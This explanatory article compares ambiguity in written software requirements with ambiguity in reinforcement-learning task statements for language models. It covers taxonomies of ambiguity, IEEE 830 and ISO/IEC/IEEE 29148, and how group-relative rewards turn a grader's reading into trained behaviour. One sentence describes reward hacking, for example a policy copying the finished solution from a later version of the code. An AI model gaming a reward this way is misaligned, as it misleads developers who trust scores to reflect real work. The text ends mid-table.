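# Ambiguity in written software requirements, and what it teaches about writing reinforcement learning tasks for language models

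## Requirements, specifications and training tasks

Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system should do, rather than how to build it. Its practitioners find out what people need from a system, write those needs down, and update the record as the needs change. Most of that record consists of ordinary sentences, which are often ambiguous, meaning that a reader can reasonably take them in more than one sense. Each of these senses is called a reading. If the programmer builds from one reading while the customer had another in mind, the program can run without errors but fail to do what the customer wanted.

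The written instructions used to train large language models have the same weakness. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each task includes written instructions that the model has to act on much as a programmer acts on a requirement, and the model usually has nobody to ask about them.

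### Requirements and the people around them

*Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) defines a requirement in three senses, as a need that a stakeholder perceives, a capability or property that a system shall have, or a written representation of such a need, capability or property. A hospital pharmacist, for instance, needs to avoid handing out two drugs that interact badly. The matching capability is a warning on the screen. The written requirement might be, "The system shall warn the user about drug interactions when a prescription is entered." Errors can arise both in choosing a capability to meet the need and in describing that capability in writing.

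A stakeholder is any person or organization that influences a system's requirements or is affected by the system. The pharmacist, the patient, the hospital that pays for the software and the technician who maintains it are all stakeholders. A requirements specification is an organized collection of requirements, typically for one system. It may be a long document, a spreadsheet or a set of entries in a tracking tool.

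Glinz distinguishes a customer requirements specification, a coarse description that the customer usually supplies, from a system requirements specification, which the supplier writes. A requirements engineer draws the requirements out of the stakeholders and documents them; this is usually a role rather than a job title. Customers, project managers, programmers and testers all work from the specification, and maintenance staff may consult it years later. These readers have different knowledge, so a phrase that is clear to a pharmacist may mean something else to a database programmer.

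Verification checks that the finished system fulfills its specification, and validation checks that it matches what the stakeholders need. When a requirement is ambiguous, a system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the programmer and the tester both take "when a prescription is entered" to mean just after the pharmacist saves it. The program passes verification, but the pharmacist wanted the warning before saving and finds it useless.

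### Why most requirements are in ordinary language

The most quoted figures on how requirements are written come from an online survey at the University of Trento. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), a handbook on ambiguity for software engineers and lawyers, reports that 71.8% of the documents available for requirements analysis were in common natural language, 15.9% in structured natural language such as forms, and 5.3% in formalized language. Those numbers add up to 93%. *Market research for requirements analysis using linguistic tools*, by Mich, Franch and Novi Inverardi, who ran the survey, gives 79%, 16% and 5%, so the handbook's 71.8% is probably a slip for 78.8%.

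Mich and colleagues collected only 151 questionnaires for the Trento survey in 1999, with a response rate of about 8% among the people they emailed, and they warn that the respondents are not a representative sample of software companies. Later surveys also found that ordinary language predominates. Zhao, Alhoshan and colleagues, in *Natural Language Processing (NLP) for Requirements Engineering (RE)*, cite a survey of 250 practitioners in which 61% said that their companies normally used natural language for requirements. In the international survey behind *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018), free-form text lists were the most common way to document functional requirements, which describe what a system does, at 42%. Text with some constraints on its form, such as user stories, came to 35%, and respondents could name several forms. The Trento and 2018 percentages measure different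 things, because the Trento question concerned the documents that analysts have to work from, many of which come from customers, while the 2018 question concerned how respondents document requirements themselves. The exact share of ordinary language is therefore uncertain, but it is clearly more common than formal notation.

Part of the explanation is commercial. Customers provide many of the documents, and a supplier cannot easily tell a customer to write in logic. Mich and colleagues add that a restricted language may push users, or even analysts, to express what the notation can represent instead of what the system has to do. Formal notation also excludes some people who could catch errors, such as a pharmacist who cannot read a formula.

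### Specifications as contracts

Michael Krieger, one of the handbook's three writers, has a law degree as well as a doctorate in mathematics, and the book treats specifications and contracts as closely related. Both are meant to describe the behavior of people or of a computer system completely, under all foreseeable circumstances. In both cases, a professional interviews a client from another field, writes the text, and asks the client's representatives to confirm that it captures what they want. In legal terms, what a specification allows the system to assume about its surroundings is a right of the system, and what the system must do is its responsibility. For example, the pharmacy program has a right to an up-to-date list of the patient's drugs and a responsibility to warn about them.

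The customer and supplier often attach the specification to their development agreement, which makes it part of a contract. Berry and colleagues point out that an ambiguity then does damage both in the software and in court. But requirements change faster and more often than contract terms. Another difference is that contracts commonly include a clause that keeps the rest in force if one part is invalid, an idea that Berry and colleagues expect any programmer to find funny.

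The comparison is most useful for understanding what happens when authors are absent. A contract preserves the terms of a deal after the parties' recollections diverge and the negotiators are replaced by people who know the deal only from the document. Specifications have the same problem, since the engineers who wrote them often move to other projects before the programmers have finished asking questions. A will is the extreme case because it takes effect only after its author has died and can no longer explain it.

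Many ambiguities are easy to resolve while the author is available. A programmer who notices two readings can ask and get an answer in five minutes. Once the author has gone, the programmer has to guess. Many readers never notice that there is a choice. They take the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one, a habit that Berry and colleagues call unconscious disambiguation. An author who is still around may catch this mistake in conversation or at a demonstration.

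In legal systems in the British tradition, courts interpret ambiguous words in a contract against the party that drafted them, which gives drafters a strong motive to write clearly. Lawyers can avoid this rule by adding a clause that names all parties as joint drafters. A truly ambiguous provision then becomes invalid, and the parties have to renegotiate it. Programmers have no comparable procedure in their daily work. When a requirement is ambiguous, the programmer's guess becomes part of the program, and whoever discovers that it differs from what was intended has to deal with the consequences.

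### How a training task works

A training task combines a task statement, an environment and a grader. For a newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, Chris Barber and JS Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build such tasks. They describe the environment as the actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the surroundings that determine what those actions do, such as a file system or a simulated website. The grader is typically automatic, either a set of tests or a second language model that compares the result with a list of criteria. The grader's score is the reward. The model being trained is the policy, meaning the rule for choosing actions, and training changes it so that it earns more reward.

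In an invented coding task, the environment holds a small program that manages a shop's customer list. The task statement is: "The export contains duplicate customers. Fix it so that each customer appears only once." The policy can open files, edit them and run the program. When the policy stops, the grader runs tests hidden from it. One test exports a list in which two records share an email address but have different names, and it passes only if the two records come out as a single line. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

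The policy attempts the same task many times, and the attempts differ because a language model chooses its output partly at random. The people whom Barber and Denain consulted mention 64 or 128 attempts per task. Suppose that in 16 of 64 attempts the new code treats records with the same email address as one customer, and passes. In the other 48 it requires the name to match as well, and fails. A common family of training methods, which includes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), learns by comparing such attempts with one another. In the simplest version, each attempt gets an advantage

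A = r − r̄,

where r is its own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the group. Here r̄ is 16/64, or 0.25, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing attempt one of −0.25. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards.) The update changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the actions in the passing attempts become more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. Over many tasks and many updates, the policy comes to favor whatever the graders reward.

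The tests settle the ambiguity without anyone having decided it, because this calculation doesn't take the author's intention into account. The author may have meant "same email address", or may have meant "same person" and forgotten, while writing the test, that married couples often share an email address. The policy moves toward matching by email in both cases, and in the second it learns to delete records of different people.

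Task builders screen for bad tasks mainly by pass rate. If all attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, so several people Barber and Denain consulted want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing models, a pass rate of zero over many attempts is most often a sign of a broken task, not an incapable model. The customer-list task would easily get through such a screen. Its 25% pass rate makes it look like a reasonably hard programming problem, but in the failing attempts the model wrote competent code and only guessed wrong about what "duplicate" meant.

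Builders worry most about reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score in a way the task's author did not intend, such as by finding the finished solution in a later version of the code. An ambiguous task statement is a different problem, because the policy may have done what a reasonable reader would do.

### The two kinds of document side by side

| | Requirements specification | Training task |
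|---|---|---|
| Author | The customer, or a requirements engineer at the supplier | A contractor or employee at a data company, a specialized startup, a software company or an AI lab |
| Text | A collection of requirements that changes during the project | A task statement, along with any files in the environment |
| Reader | Programmers, testers, customers and managers | The policy, over many attempts |
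| Check of the result | Tests, and the judgment of stakeholders | The grader's score |
| Chance to ask | Good at first, worse once the authors move on | Usually none, though interest in tasks that include a user is growing |

The person who writes a training task can be further from its reader than an engineer who has changed projects. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, according to estimates collected by Barber and Denain. Many come from outside firms, which do not always know whether a lab uses their work for reinforcement learning or to produce model solutions for the policy to copy. These contractors may never learn how the policy interpreted the task statement.

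The larger difference is that a customer can reject a program that passes every test, whereas in training the score alone determines how an attempt affects the update. A customer's rejection often reveals an ambiguity in the requirements. People can improve a training task beforehand and read samples of the attempts, but no customer reviews every attempt to say whether it is what she wanted.

An Anthropic guide describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for AI agents, that found a mismatch between a task's description and its tests. The task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests look for the script at one particular path, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. The guide advises that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description, a principle that requirements engineers would recognize. This fault distorts the measurement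 when a finished model is evaluated, and in training it would also shape the model by rewarding a lucky guess about file paths as if it were skill.

Advice on writing requirements, however, comes from experience with human readers, who share much of the author's background, generally want the customer to be satisfied, and can stop work to ask a question. A policy may interpret the text differently, because training rewards it for its score and not for finding out what the author meant. Some of the advice concerns only the text and may hold for any reader, but some relies on a cooperative reader without saying so, and the question is which advice still holds for a reader trained on a score.

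## The kinds of ambiguity in written requirements

Some ambiguities are visible in the wording of a requirement, while others are apparent only to a reader who knows the customer's business. They need different remedies, since a glossary can fix the meaning of a word but can't supply what the customer forgot to mention. In their 2003 handbook, Berry and colleagues divide linguistic ambiguity into four broad classes. Lexical ambiguity comes from a word with several meanings, syntactic ambiguity from the grammar, semantic ambiguity from the logic of the sentence, and pragmatic ambiguity from the context. A sentence can belong to more than one class. Many of the handbook's examples are everyday sentences, so some of the requirements below are invented to match them.

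### Words and grammar

Lexical ambiguity takes two main forms. In homonymy, two unrelated words look and sound the same, like the "bank" that holds money and the "bank" of a river. A requirement that a boating app "shall show the nearest bank" could refer to either. In polysemy, one word has several related meanings, as "green" can mean the color or "unripe".

Polysemy causes much more trouble in requirements than homonymy because a reader needs more detailed context to choose between related meanings, according to *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001). In one of its examples, an alarm "is turned off" when two buttons are pressed, which could mean that the current sound stops or that the device will sound no more alarms. Some polysemy affects whole groups of words. "Building", "writing" and, in software, "export" can each refer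 to a process or its product. *Taming Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements* (Kamsties and Paech, 2000) points out that a glossary helps only partly, since the meaning of a term can shift during a project.

Syntactic ambiguity occurs when the same words have more than one grammatical structure, each with its own meaning. Berry and colleagues distinguish four kinds.

In an analytical ambiguity, the roles of the words within a phrase are uncertain. A "Tibetan history teacher" may teach Tibetan history, or may be a Tibetan who teaches history. The requirement "The pharmacist shall complete the new patient form" could refer to a form for new patients or a new form for all patients.

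An attachment ambiguity arises when a phrase can modify two different parts of the sentence. In "The police shot the rioters with guns", the guns may have been in the hands of the police or the rioters. Kamsties and colleagues give the requirement "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours", which could call for a forecast or for a display of the current weather that stays on for a day.

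Coordination ambiguity involves "and" or "or". Sometimes a modifier may cover one or both of the joined words, as in "young man and woman". In other cases two conjunctions compete. One of the handbook's requirements concerns aircraft that are non-friendly (N) and have an unknown mission (U) or could enter restricted airspace within five minutes (R). Such aircraft shall raise an alert, but the condition can be either

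(N ∧ U) ∨ R or N ∧ (U ∨ R),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Under the first reading, a friendly aircraft near restricted airspace raises an alert, and under the second it does not. Formal logic has a convention that "and" binds more tightly than "or", but ordinary English has none.

In an elliptical ambiguity, the reader cannot tell whether the writer left words out, or which words. "Perot knows a richer man than Trump" may mean that Perot knows a man who is richer than Trump, or that he knows a richer man than Trump knows. "The program shall warn the patient before the doctor" could mean that the program must warn the patient before it warns the doctor, or before the doctor warns the patient.

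### The logic of the sentence

A sentence can have several readings even when each word has one meaning and the grammar has one structure. This is semantic ambiguity, and its main form concerns scope, meaning how much of the sentence a word like "all", "a" or "not" applies to. The handbook's example is "All linguists prefer a theory." Its two readings in predicate logic are

∀x (Linguist(x) → ∃y (Theory(y) ∧ Prefers(x, y)))

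∃y (Theory(y) ∧ ∀x (Linguist(x) → Prefers(x, y))).

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∃y means "there is at least one y", and the arrow means "if … then". In the first formula, each linguist prefers some theory, and different linguists may prefer different ones. In the second, there is a single theory that they all prefer. The second formula implies the first, but not vice versa.

The same pattern appears in requirements. In his slides *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, Berry (2007) discusses the sentence "All the lights in any room have a single on-off switch." In a room with six lights, an electrician could install six switches or one. Berry also finds a less obvious reading, in which each light has one switch but may share it with another light.

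Background knowledge often hides an ambiguity of scope. Hardly anyone reads "All persons have a unique national insurance number" to mean that everyone shares one number. Berry and colleagues replace the last three words with the nonsense word "qwertyuiop", and it is no longer clear whether each person has a different one or everyone shares the same one. A programmer who is new to a field meets many real terms that are as uninformative as "qwertyuiop".

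Negation adds more possible readings. "No one has seen a pig with wings" may mean that no such pig exists, or that one exists and has never been seen. A more serious case would be "All users shall not see the audit log." Nobody may see the log if ∀ is outside the negation (∀x ¬Sees(x)). If the negation is outside (¬∀x Sees(x)), the log must be hidden from at least one user, and the rest may read it.

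Plural nouns can cause similar confusion without any word like "all". One of the handbook's writers took two identical envelopes to a post office, where the clerk told him, "Both cost $1.50." He thought $1.50 was the total and handed over $2.00, but she meant $1.50 each and wanted $3.00.

### Context

Pragmatic ambiguity depends on the surrounding text, the situation or what the reader already knows. Berry and colleagues treat two kinds in detail.

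A referential ambiguity occurs when a word or phrase could refer back to more than one thing mentioned earlier. The handbook's example is "The trucks shall treat the roads before they freeze". Anyone who knows what gritting trucks do will take "they" to mean the roads, although the grammar also allows the trucks. Knowledge of the subject helps less in an example from Kamsties and Paech, in which a bank customer enters a card and a numeric code, and the machine rejects the card "if it is not valid". "It" could be the card or the code. A noun phrase such as "the roads" is also ambiguous if the document has already mentioned several sets of roads.

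Deictic ambiguity concerns words such as "now", "here" and "she" when they point to a time, place or person in the context. In "Every student thinks she is a genius", "she" may refer back to each student or point to one particular woman. The handbook gives no purely deictic example because it would need too much context, but a specification for a virtual pet, quoted by Kamsties and colleagues, comes close. The pet is born when the user pulls out a paper strip, changes form after its first night and changes again "After 2 days". The two days could be counted from birth or from the first change. Kamsties and colleagues classify this as discourse ambiguity, but the programmer has the same difficulty of working out what the phrase refers to.

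### Vagueness and generality

A word can cover several cases without being ambiguous. Berry and colleagues call "cousin" general because a listener can understand "Sue is visiting her cousin" without deciding whether the cousin is a man or a woman. They call "bank" ambiguous because no broader meaning of the word covers both a riverbank and a financial institution, so a listener has to decide which one "We finally reached the bank" refers to.

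A vague word has borderline cases that no investigation can settle. Knowing that a man's height is exactly 1.8 meters, for example, doesn't settle whether he is tall. A requirement is vague if it is unclear how to measure whether the system meets it, as with "fast response time". Replacing "fast" with "within 0.5 seconds" removes the borderline cases, but Berry and colleagues warn that an arbitrary number may miss what the customer cared about.

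Kamsties and Paech turn these distinctions into a practical test. A requirement is ambiguous if it has a definite number of separate readings and no general meaning that covers them all. It is vague or general if one general meaning covers a continuous range of possibilities, and only vague requirements have borderline cases. They add that requirements should be general from a designer's point of view, because a specification should leave design decisions open. For example, a requirement that lets the pharmacy program's warning be red or yellow is not defective if the customer would accept either color.

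The handbook is not always consistent with its own definitions. It first treats a requirement to use a small display format "for up to 12 aircraft" as ambiguous, and later as vague. By its own definitions the requirement is ambiguous, because it has exactly two readings, one that includes the twelfth aircraft and one that excludes it, with no borderline case.

Some words are both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even after a reader settles on emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular remark is harmful.

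### What only an expert notices

Anyone who pays close attention to language can find the ambiguities described so far. Berry and colleagues contrast them with software-engineering ambiguities, which only a reader who knows the domain can see. In an example from Kamsties and Paech, a bank waives a monthly charge if the customer "maintains a minimum balance". This could refer to the balance on every day or to the monthly average, and the two differ because a checking account's balance jumps on payday and then falls for the rest of the month. The handbook's example is a rule for shutting off pumps, which looks clear to anyone who does not know that the water in the tank has waves. The "duplicate customers" in the earlier training task are similar, because only someone who remembers that married couples may share an email address will see the problem.

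Domain knowledge can also remove an apparent ambiguity. "Generate a dial tone" may look incomplete to an outsider, but a telephone engineer knows that a national standard defines the tone. The ambiguity returns if the system must work in several countries with conflicting standards. Kamsties and Paech therefore call a requirement ambiguous only if it has more than one reading for someone who knows the rest of the document, the application, the kind of system and the way the project works.

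One requirements document that Kamsties examined for his dissertation contained 4 linguistic ambiguities and 54 that depended on such knowledge. Kamsties and colleagues say that the second kind also predominated in the other documents they investigated. They also cite experiments in which people usually preferred one reading of a linguistically ambiguous sentence once they took its context into account. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), which treats the prompt given to a coding agent as a kind of software requirement, instead cites earlier research that ranks coordination, referential and attachment ambiguity as the most consequential sources of misreading. Both claims could be true, because the ranking concerns how much ambiguities matter rather than how often they occur. An analyst can also find those three kinds from the text alone, which may make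 them easier to study.

The handbook also distinguishes poor expression from missing information, a distinction it takes from the consultants Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg. In their example, the task is to create "a means for protecting a small group of human beings" from a hostile environment. An igloo, a Bavarian castle or a space station would meet this requirement. The writer has left out the cost, the size, the materials and the nature of the environment, and nobody can recover these by rereading the sentence more carefully. The phrase "small group" is poorly expressed, because it could mean 5 people or 100.

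The handbook deals mainly with poor expression. It uses the distinction between poor expression and missing information to explain why some requirements engineers reject all ambiguity while others accept it for a time. Those who reject it are usually thinking of poor expression, and those who accept it are thinking of missing information, which the customer may not be able to supply yet.

### How later schemes redraw the classes

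The boundaries between kinds of ambiguity were uncertain from the start. Berry and colleagues list coordination under both syntactic and semantic ambiguity, and place referential ambiguity on the border between semantics and pragmatics. They also describe "language error", in which a mistake in grammar or word choice gives the reader a meaning the writer did not intend.

By 2007, Berry had drawn the taxonomy as a tree with a separate branch for language error. One of his examples is "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam." Under the strict rule, "only" limits the word right after it, so the filter marks spam but does not delete it. Most native speakers, however, take the sentence to mean that the filter marks nothing except spam. Either behavior would be sensible, so a careful reader has to wonder whether the writer knew the rule.

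In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues (2014) sort ambiguity in laws that regulate software into six types: lexical, syntactic, semantic and referential ambiguity, vagueness, and incompleteness. They include the last two because a vague or incomplete statement has no single clear reading. Engineers cannot rewrite the laws they have to comply with, so they need to notice every place where they might have to consult a lawyer.

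Massey and colleagues asked 17 graduate students to apply these types to 104 lines of a US regulation on electronic health records. In 50 minutes, the students found an average of 33.47 ambiguities each. Vagueness was the most common type, with nearly ten per student, and semantic ambiguity was the least common, with fewer than two. One rule required systems to end a session after a "predetermined time of inactivity". Most students thought this was vague or incomplete, but one noticed that "time" could also mean a time of day, in which case the system would log users off after closing time.

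The six types covered 97.5% of the ambiguities, but this is weaker support for the list than it sounds, because "vagueness" and "incompleteness" are broad enough to fit almost anything. The students did not agree closely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their counts by type scored 0.316, and their judgments of whether each paragraph was ambiguous scored only 0.045. Students with a policy background found 4.4 times as many lexical ambiguities as the technologists did, while the technologists found 1.8 times as many cases of incompleteness as the policy students. A list of types may show people where to look, but these results give little reason to trust it for counting defects.

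Researchers who work with language models divide the types differently again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Ambiguity Types for NLP*, list eleven types, including the collective or distributive ambiguity of the post office example, where "both" could mean the pair or each envelope. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) adapts their list to coding requests and merges this type with syntactic and scope ambiguity into a class for unclear logical structure. The Orchid benchmark, from *Clarity Is Not Assumed* by Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), classifies the pronoun "it" under syntactic ambiguity and missing detail under vagueness. Anyone comparing figures from two such studies must first check what each study includes in each type.

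### Implied meaning

Berry and colleagues leave out three topics in pragmatics because they think these topics "do not concern contracts and requirements documents". One is conversational implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker suggests without stating. For example, "Some gems in this box are fake" suggests that others are real, though Li and colleagues point out that someone who has checked only a few gems could say it without meaning that.

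Implicature does matter in requirements. Consider "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown." Strictly, this covers only what happens when there is an error. Many readers also infer that the system must not show the message otherwise, and linguists often explain the step from "if" to "only if" as an implicature. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, showed 12 conditional sentences to 104 people who work with requirements and asked what would happen if the condition did not hold. In 46.9% of the answers the consequence would not occur either, and in 51% the sentence left the matter open. (The remaining 2.1% said that it would occur anyway.)

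Respondents disagreed even when the subject was familiar. For sentences about an automatic car door, which most people understand, 54.3% of the answers took the "only if" reading and 45% did not. Nearly all the respondents worked in Germany and were not native speakers of English, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. But with a split this even, two testers could easily write different tests from the same sentence, and only one of them would check that no message appears when there is no error.

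The handbook also leaves out speech acts, the things people do with a sentence, such as stating a fact or giving an order. Kamsties and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the handbook, had already published an example in 2001. A specification stated that the doors of a lift never open at a floor unless the lift is stationary there. This could be a fact about an existing mechanical lock or an order to make the software keep the doors shut. If the programmers take it as a fact and there is no lock, nothing stops the doors from opening.

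In general English, much ambiguity comes from implied meaning and other effects of context. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) estimates that the ambiguity is pragmatic in 44.8% of the ambiguous sentences it collected, lexical in 20.0%, and syntactic in 8.6%. Requirements are more formal than most of these sentences, so their proportions may differ.

### A coding task, type by type

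This invented task statement looks easy: "Write a script that exports old orders and invoices from the archive. All customers get a file. If an invoice is unpaid, mark it. Delete them after 30 days. Keep the export simple."

| Words | Type | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| "the export" | Polysemy | The script, or the files it produces |
| "old orders and invoices" | Coordination | Only old invoices, or invoices of any age |
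| "from the archive" | Attachment | Both kinds of record come from the archive, or only the invoices do |
| "All customers get a file" | Scope | One file for each customer, or one that they all share |
| "them" | Referential | The exported files, or the orders and invoices themselves |
| "after 30 days" | Deictic | 30 days after the export, or after the date on the record |
| "unpaid" | Software-engineering | Includes partly paid invoices, or does not |
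| "If an invoice is unpaid, mark it" | Implicature | Paid invoices must have no mark, or the statement leaves this open |
| "old", "simple" | Vagueness | A range with no clear boundary |
| "a file" | Missing information, or generality | Any format, or one that the author did not name |

The first eight rows have two readings each, which gives 2⁸, or 256, combinations. Many are unlikely, but some wrong choices would do serious harm on their own. A shared file would show every customer the other customers' invoices, and the wrong reading of "them" would delete the shop's records.

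*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer list for missing information. It is a set of programming tasks from which two doctoral students deleted necessary details. Its ten types include output format, units, rules for breaking ties and edge cases. An edge case here is a customer with no orders, who might get an empty file or none. None of the ten types is specifically about grammar, although the paper opens with the instruction "Output the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

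How to classify the last row of the table depends on the grader. If the tests accept any readable file, "a file" is merely general, and the policy can choose the format. If they accept only a comma-separated file, the phrase omits information the policy needs.

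## What the standards ask for: one reading and a way to check it

Published standards list the qualities a good requirement should have. Two of these directly concern ambiguity. A requirement should have only one reading, and someone should be able to check whether the finished system meets it.

### IEEE 830

The older of the two main standards is IEEE 830, the *Recommended Practice for Software Requirements Specifications* from IEEE (1998), a professional association of engineers. Nobody has to follow it unless a contract or an employer demands it. Under IEEE 830, a good specification is correct, unambiguous, complete, consistent, ranked for importance or stability, verifiable, modifiable and traceable. (The last of these means that a reader can find out where each requirement came from.)

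IEEE defines a specification as unambiguous "if, and only if, every requirement stated therein has only one interpretation". At a minimum, writers should use a single term for each characteristic of the product and put any term with several meanings in a glossary. IEEE also recommends that an independent party review the text. The text should be unambiguous to both its writers and its users, which is difficult because the two groups often have different backgrounds, and a notation that helps developers can make the text harder for users to follow.

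A requirement is verifiable if a person or a machine can check, by some finite and cost-effective process, that the product meets it. If nobody can devise such a process, the writers should remove or revise the requirement. IEEE's examples of unverifiable wording include "works well", "good human interface" and "shall usually happen", because nobody can define "well", "good" or "usually". An acceptable requirement is that the program produce output within 20 seconds of an event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds 100% of the time. IEEE also rejects "a typist can do function X" in favor of a sentence that specifies the typist's grade, an hour of training and a time limit.

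One of the failing examples, "the program shall never enter an infinite loop", has no vague words, but IEEE calls it theoretically impossible to test. A tester who has watched a program run for an hour cannot tell whether it would have stopped a minute later. A violation of the 30-second limit is visible after 30 seconds, but no finite number of test runs can prove that the limit holds 100% of the time. IEEE's model example is therefore verifiable only if engineers accept a reasonable sample of runs, or analyze the code as well as running it.

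A requirement can have only one reading and be easy to test, yet still be incorrect. A specification is correct if the software should meet every requirement in it, and IEEE warns that no tool or procedure ensures correctness.

### ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148

IEEE reaffirmed its standard in 2009, but a joint standard with two international bodies, ISO and IEC, superseded it in 2011. The current version of the joint standard is the second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), usually called by its number, 29148. The three bodies confirmed it in April 2025. They say a third edition will replace it, but that edition is still a committee draft, and the comment period on it closed on April 16, 2026.

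The main change from IEEE 830 is that 29148 separates the qualities of a single requirement from those of a set. *ImReq* (Inthongsuk, Balee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes nine qualities of a single requirement. The requirement should be necessary, feasible, correct, complete, unambiguous, verifiable, singular (stating exactly one capability), appropriate in its level of detail, and consistent with the project's template and style. The accepted ways to verify it are inspection, analysis, demonstration and test.

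A set of requirements should be complete and consistent as a whole, so reviewers need to judge the set as well as each requirement. In an example from IEEE 830, one requirement makes all lights green and another makes all lights blue. Each has one reading and is easy to check, and the conflict appears only when someone compares them.

However, judging requirements one at a time can leave some ambiguities undetected. Inthongsuk and colleagues count "unambiguous" among the six qualities that a reviewer can assess from the sentence alone, and use project documents only to judge whether a requirement is correct, feasible and necessary. Reading the sentence alone works for faults of grammar, but it would miss the ambiguities that only a domain expert notices, which outnumbered the linguistic ones in the documents that Kamsties and colleagues investigated.

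The standard also lists wordings to avoid. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer, Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2016) derives nine types from the first edition's list and illustrates most of them with sentences like those below.

| Wording | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "user friendly", "cost effective" | No objective definition |
| Ambiguous adverbs and adjectives | "almost always", "significant" | Unspecific by nature |
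| Loopholes | "As far as possible" | The system can do less, and how much less is unclear |
| Open-ended, non-verifiable terms | "sufficient" accuracy | The developer can choose what counts |
| Superlatives | The "highest" resolution | Compares the system with all others |
| Comparatives | "more exact" information | The basis of comparison may be unclear |
| Negative statements | The system must not sign off users due to timeouts | Leaves out what it should do instead |
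| Vague pronouns | "services for applications, which must communicate" | "Which" could be the services or the applications |
| Incomplete references | A white paper cited without its location | The reader cannot find it |

The standard gives two reasons for avoiding such wording: it often makes requirements difficult or impossible to verify, or it may allow several interpretations. Most of the entries fit the first reason better because they are vague or leave something out. Only the pronouns typically produce two distinct readings. None of the nine types covers attachment, coordination or scope. For example, the requirement to show the weather "for the next 24 hours" is ambiguous but contains nothing on the list.

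The types also overlap. Femmer and colleagues acknowledge that the first two and the open-ended terms are closely related. *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* (2024) merges loopholes with open-ended terms because the definitions do not distinguish the two. The overlap matters little to a writer who uses the list as a reminder, but it affects tools that search for such wording and count what they find.

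According to *ReqSeek* (2026), the standard also reserves the verbs "shall", "should", "may" and "will" to signal what kind of provision a sentence makes, and "shall" generally marks a mandatory requirement. Under this convention, "The backend uses PostgreSQL" is not a requirement. Following the convention would have reduced the trouble with the lift doors that "never open" between floors, because "shall never open" is clearly an instruction to the programmers.

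Inthongsuk and colleagues cite a survey of 90 requirements engineers in which about 47% were unfamiliar with the standard. Those who knew such standards usually applied them by personal choice, not because their organization required it.

### Ten readers and the eleventh

The demand for only one interpretation may be impossible to meet if taken literally. Berry and colleagues argue that someone will always understand a specification differently from someone else. They compare ambiguities to bugs. No program is free of bugs, but people work around the known ones and get useful results. Likewise, a specification is useful if most of the implementers, customers and users understand it well enough that the software built from it usually does what most people expect.

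Davis, whose work on requirements the handbook cites, proposed testing a sentence from the specification by asking ten people to interpret it. If they give more than one interpretation, the sentence is probably ambiguous. Berry and colleagues would drop the "probably", since two interpretations are enough to prove ambiguity. They consider the test weaker when all ten people agree, because an eleventh may find another reading.

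A short calculation gives an idea of how often this could happen. If a fraction p of all readers would take a second reading, the chance that ten readers chosen at random all miss it is

(1 − p)¹⁰.

If one person in four would take a second reading, the chance that none of ten people takes it is about 6%, so the test will usually expose it. If only one in ten would take it, the chance is about 35%. Ten matching answers therefore make a common second reading unlikely, but they are weak evidence that none exists.

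The calculation assumes that the readers are independent, and colleagues with the same training may not be. The handbook's pump rule requires the pumps to shut off if the water level stays above 100 meters for more than four seconds. That level could be the mean, median, root mean square (the square root of the average squared level) or minimum over the past four seconds. The project's software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the other readings, and so did the handbook's writers when they first read the rule. Ten programmers could easily have done the same. This reading was dangerous because the tank had large, rapid waves. If the water dips below 100 meters for an instant in every four-second period, the pumps keep running, however high the average level is.

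Berry and colleagues say that the standard choice in many other branches of engineering would be the root mean square. Ten engineers from one of those branches might therefore also agree with one another, but on a different reading. Harwell and four colleagues, whom the handbook quotes, require only that users "with similar backgrounds" interpret a requirement the same way. The pump requirement could meet that definition within each group. It would fail IEEE's stricter standard, under which the text must be unambiguous to both its writers and its users. The stricter standard is the one that matters when one group writes the requirement and the other builds the system, so Davis's test needs readers from every group that will work from the text.

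The form of the question also matters. Readers asked to interpret "for up to 12 aircraft" may repeat "up to 12" even if they disagree about whether it includes 12. Asking what the display should do with exactly 12 aircraft reveals the disagreement.

### Four requirements

IEEE 830 states that an ambiguous requirement is, in general, not verifiable. This is strictly true, because nobody can check a product against a requirement without first deciding what it means. In practice, a tester often settles on one reading without noticing the other, and then the check may be easy. The table below therefore counts a requirement as verifiable if each of its readings has a finite, cost-effective check, which makes verifiability independent of ambiguity.

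| Requirement | One reading? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| "The login page shall reject passwords of fewer than 12 characters." | Yes | Yes. Try passwords of 11 and 12 characters. |
| "The program shall never enter an infinite loop." | Yes | No. A tester cannot wait forever. |
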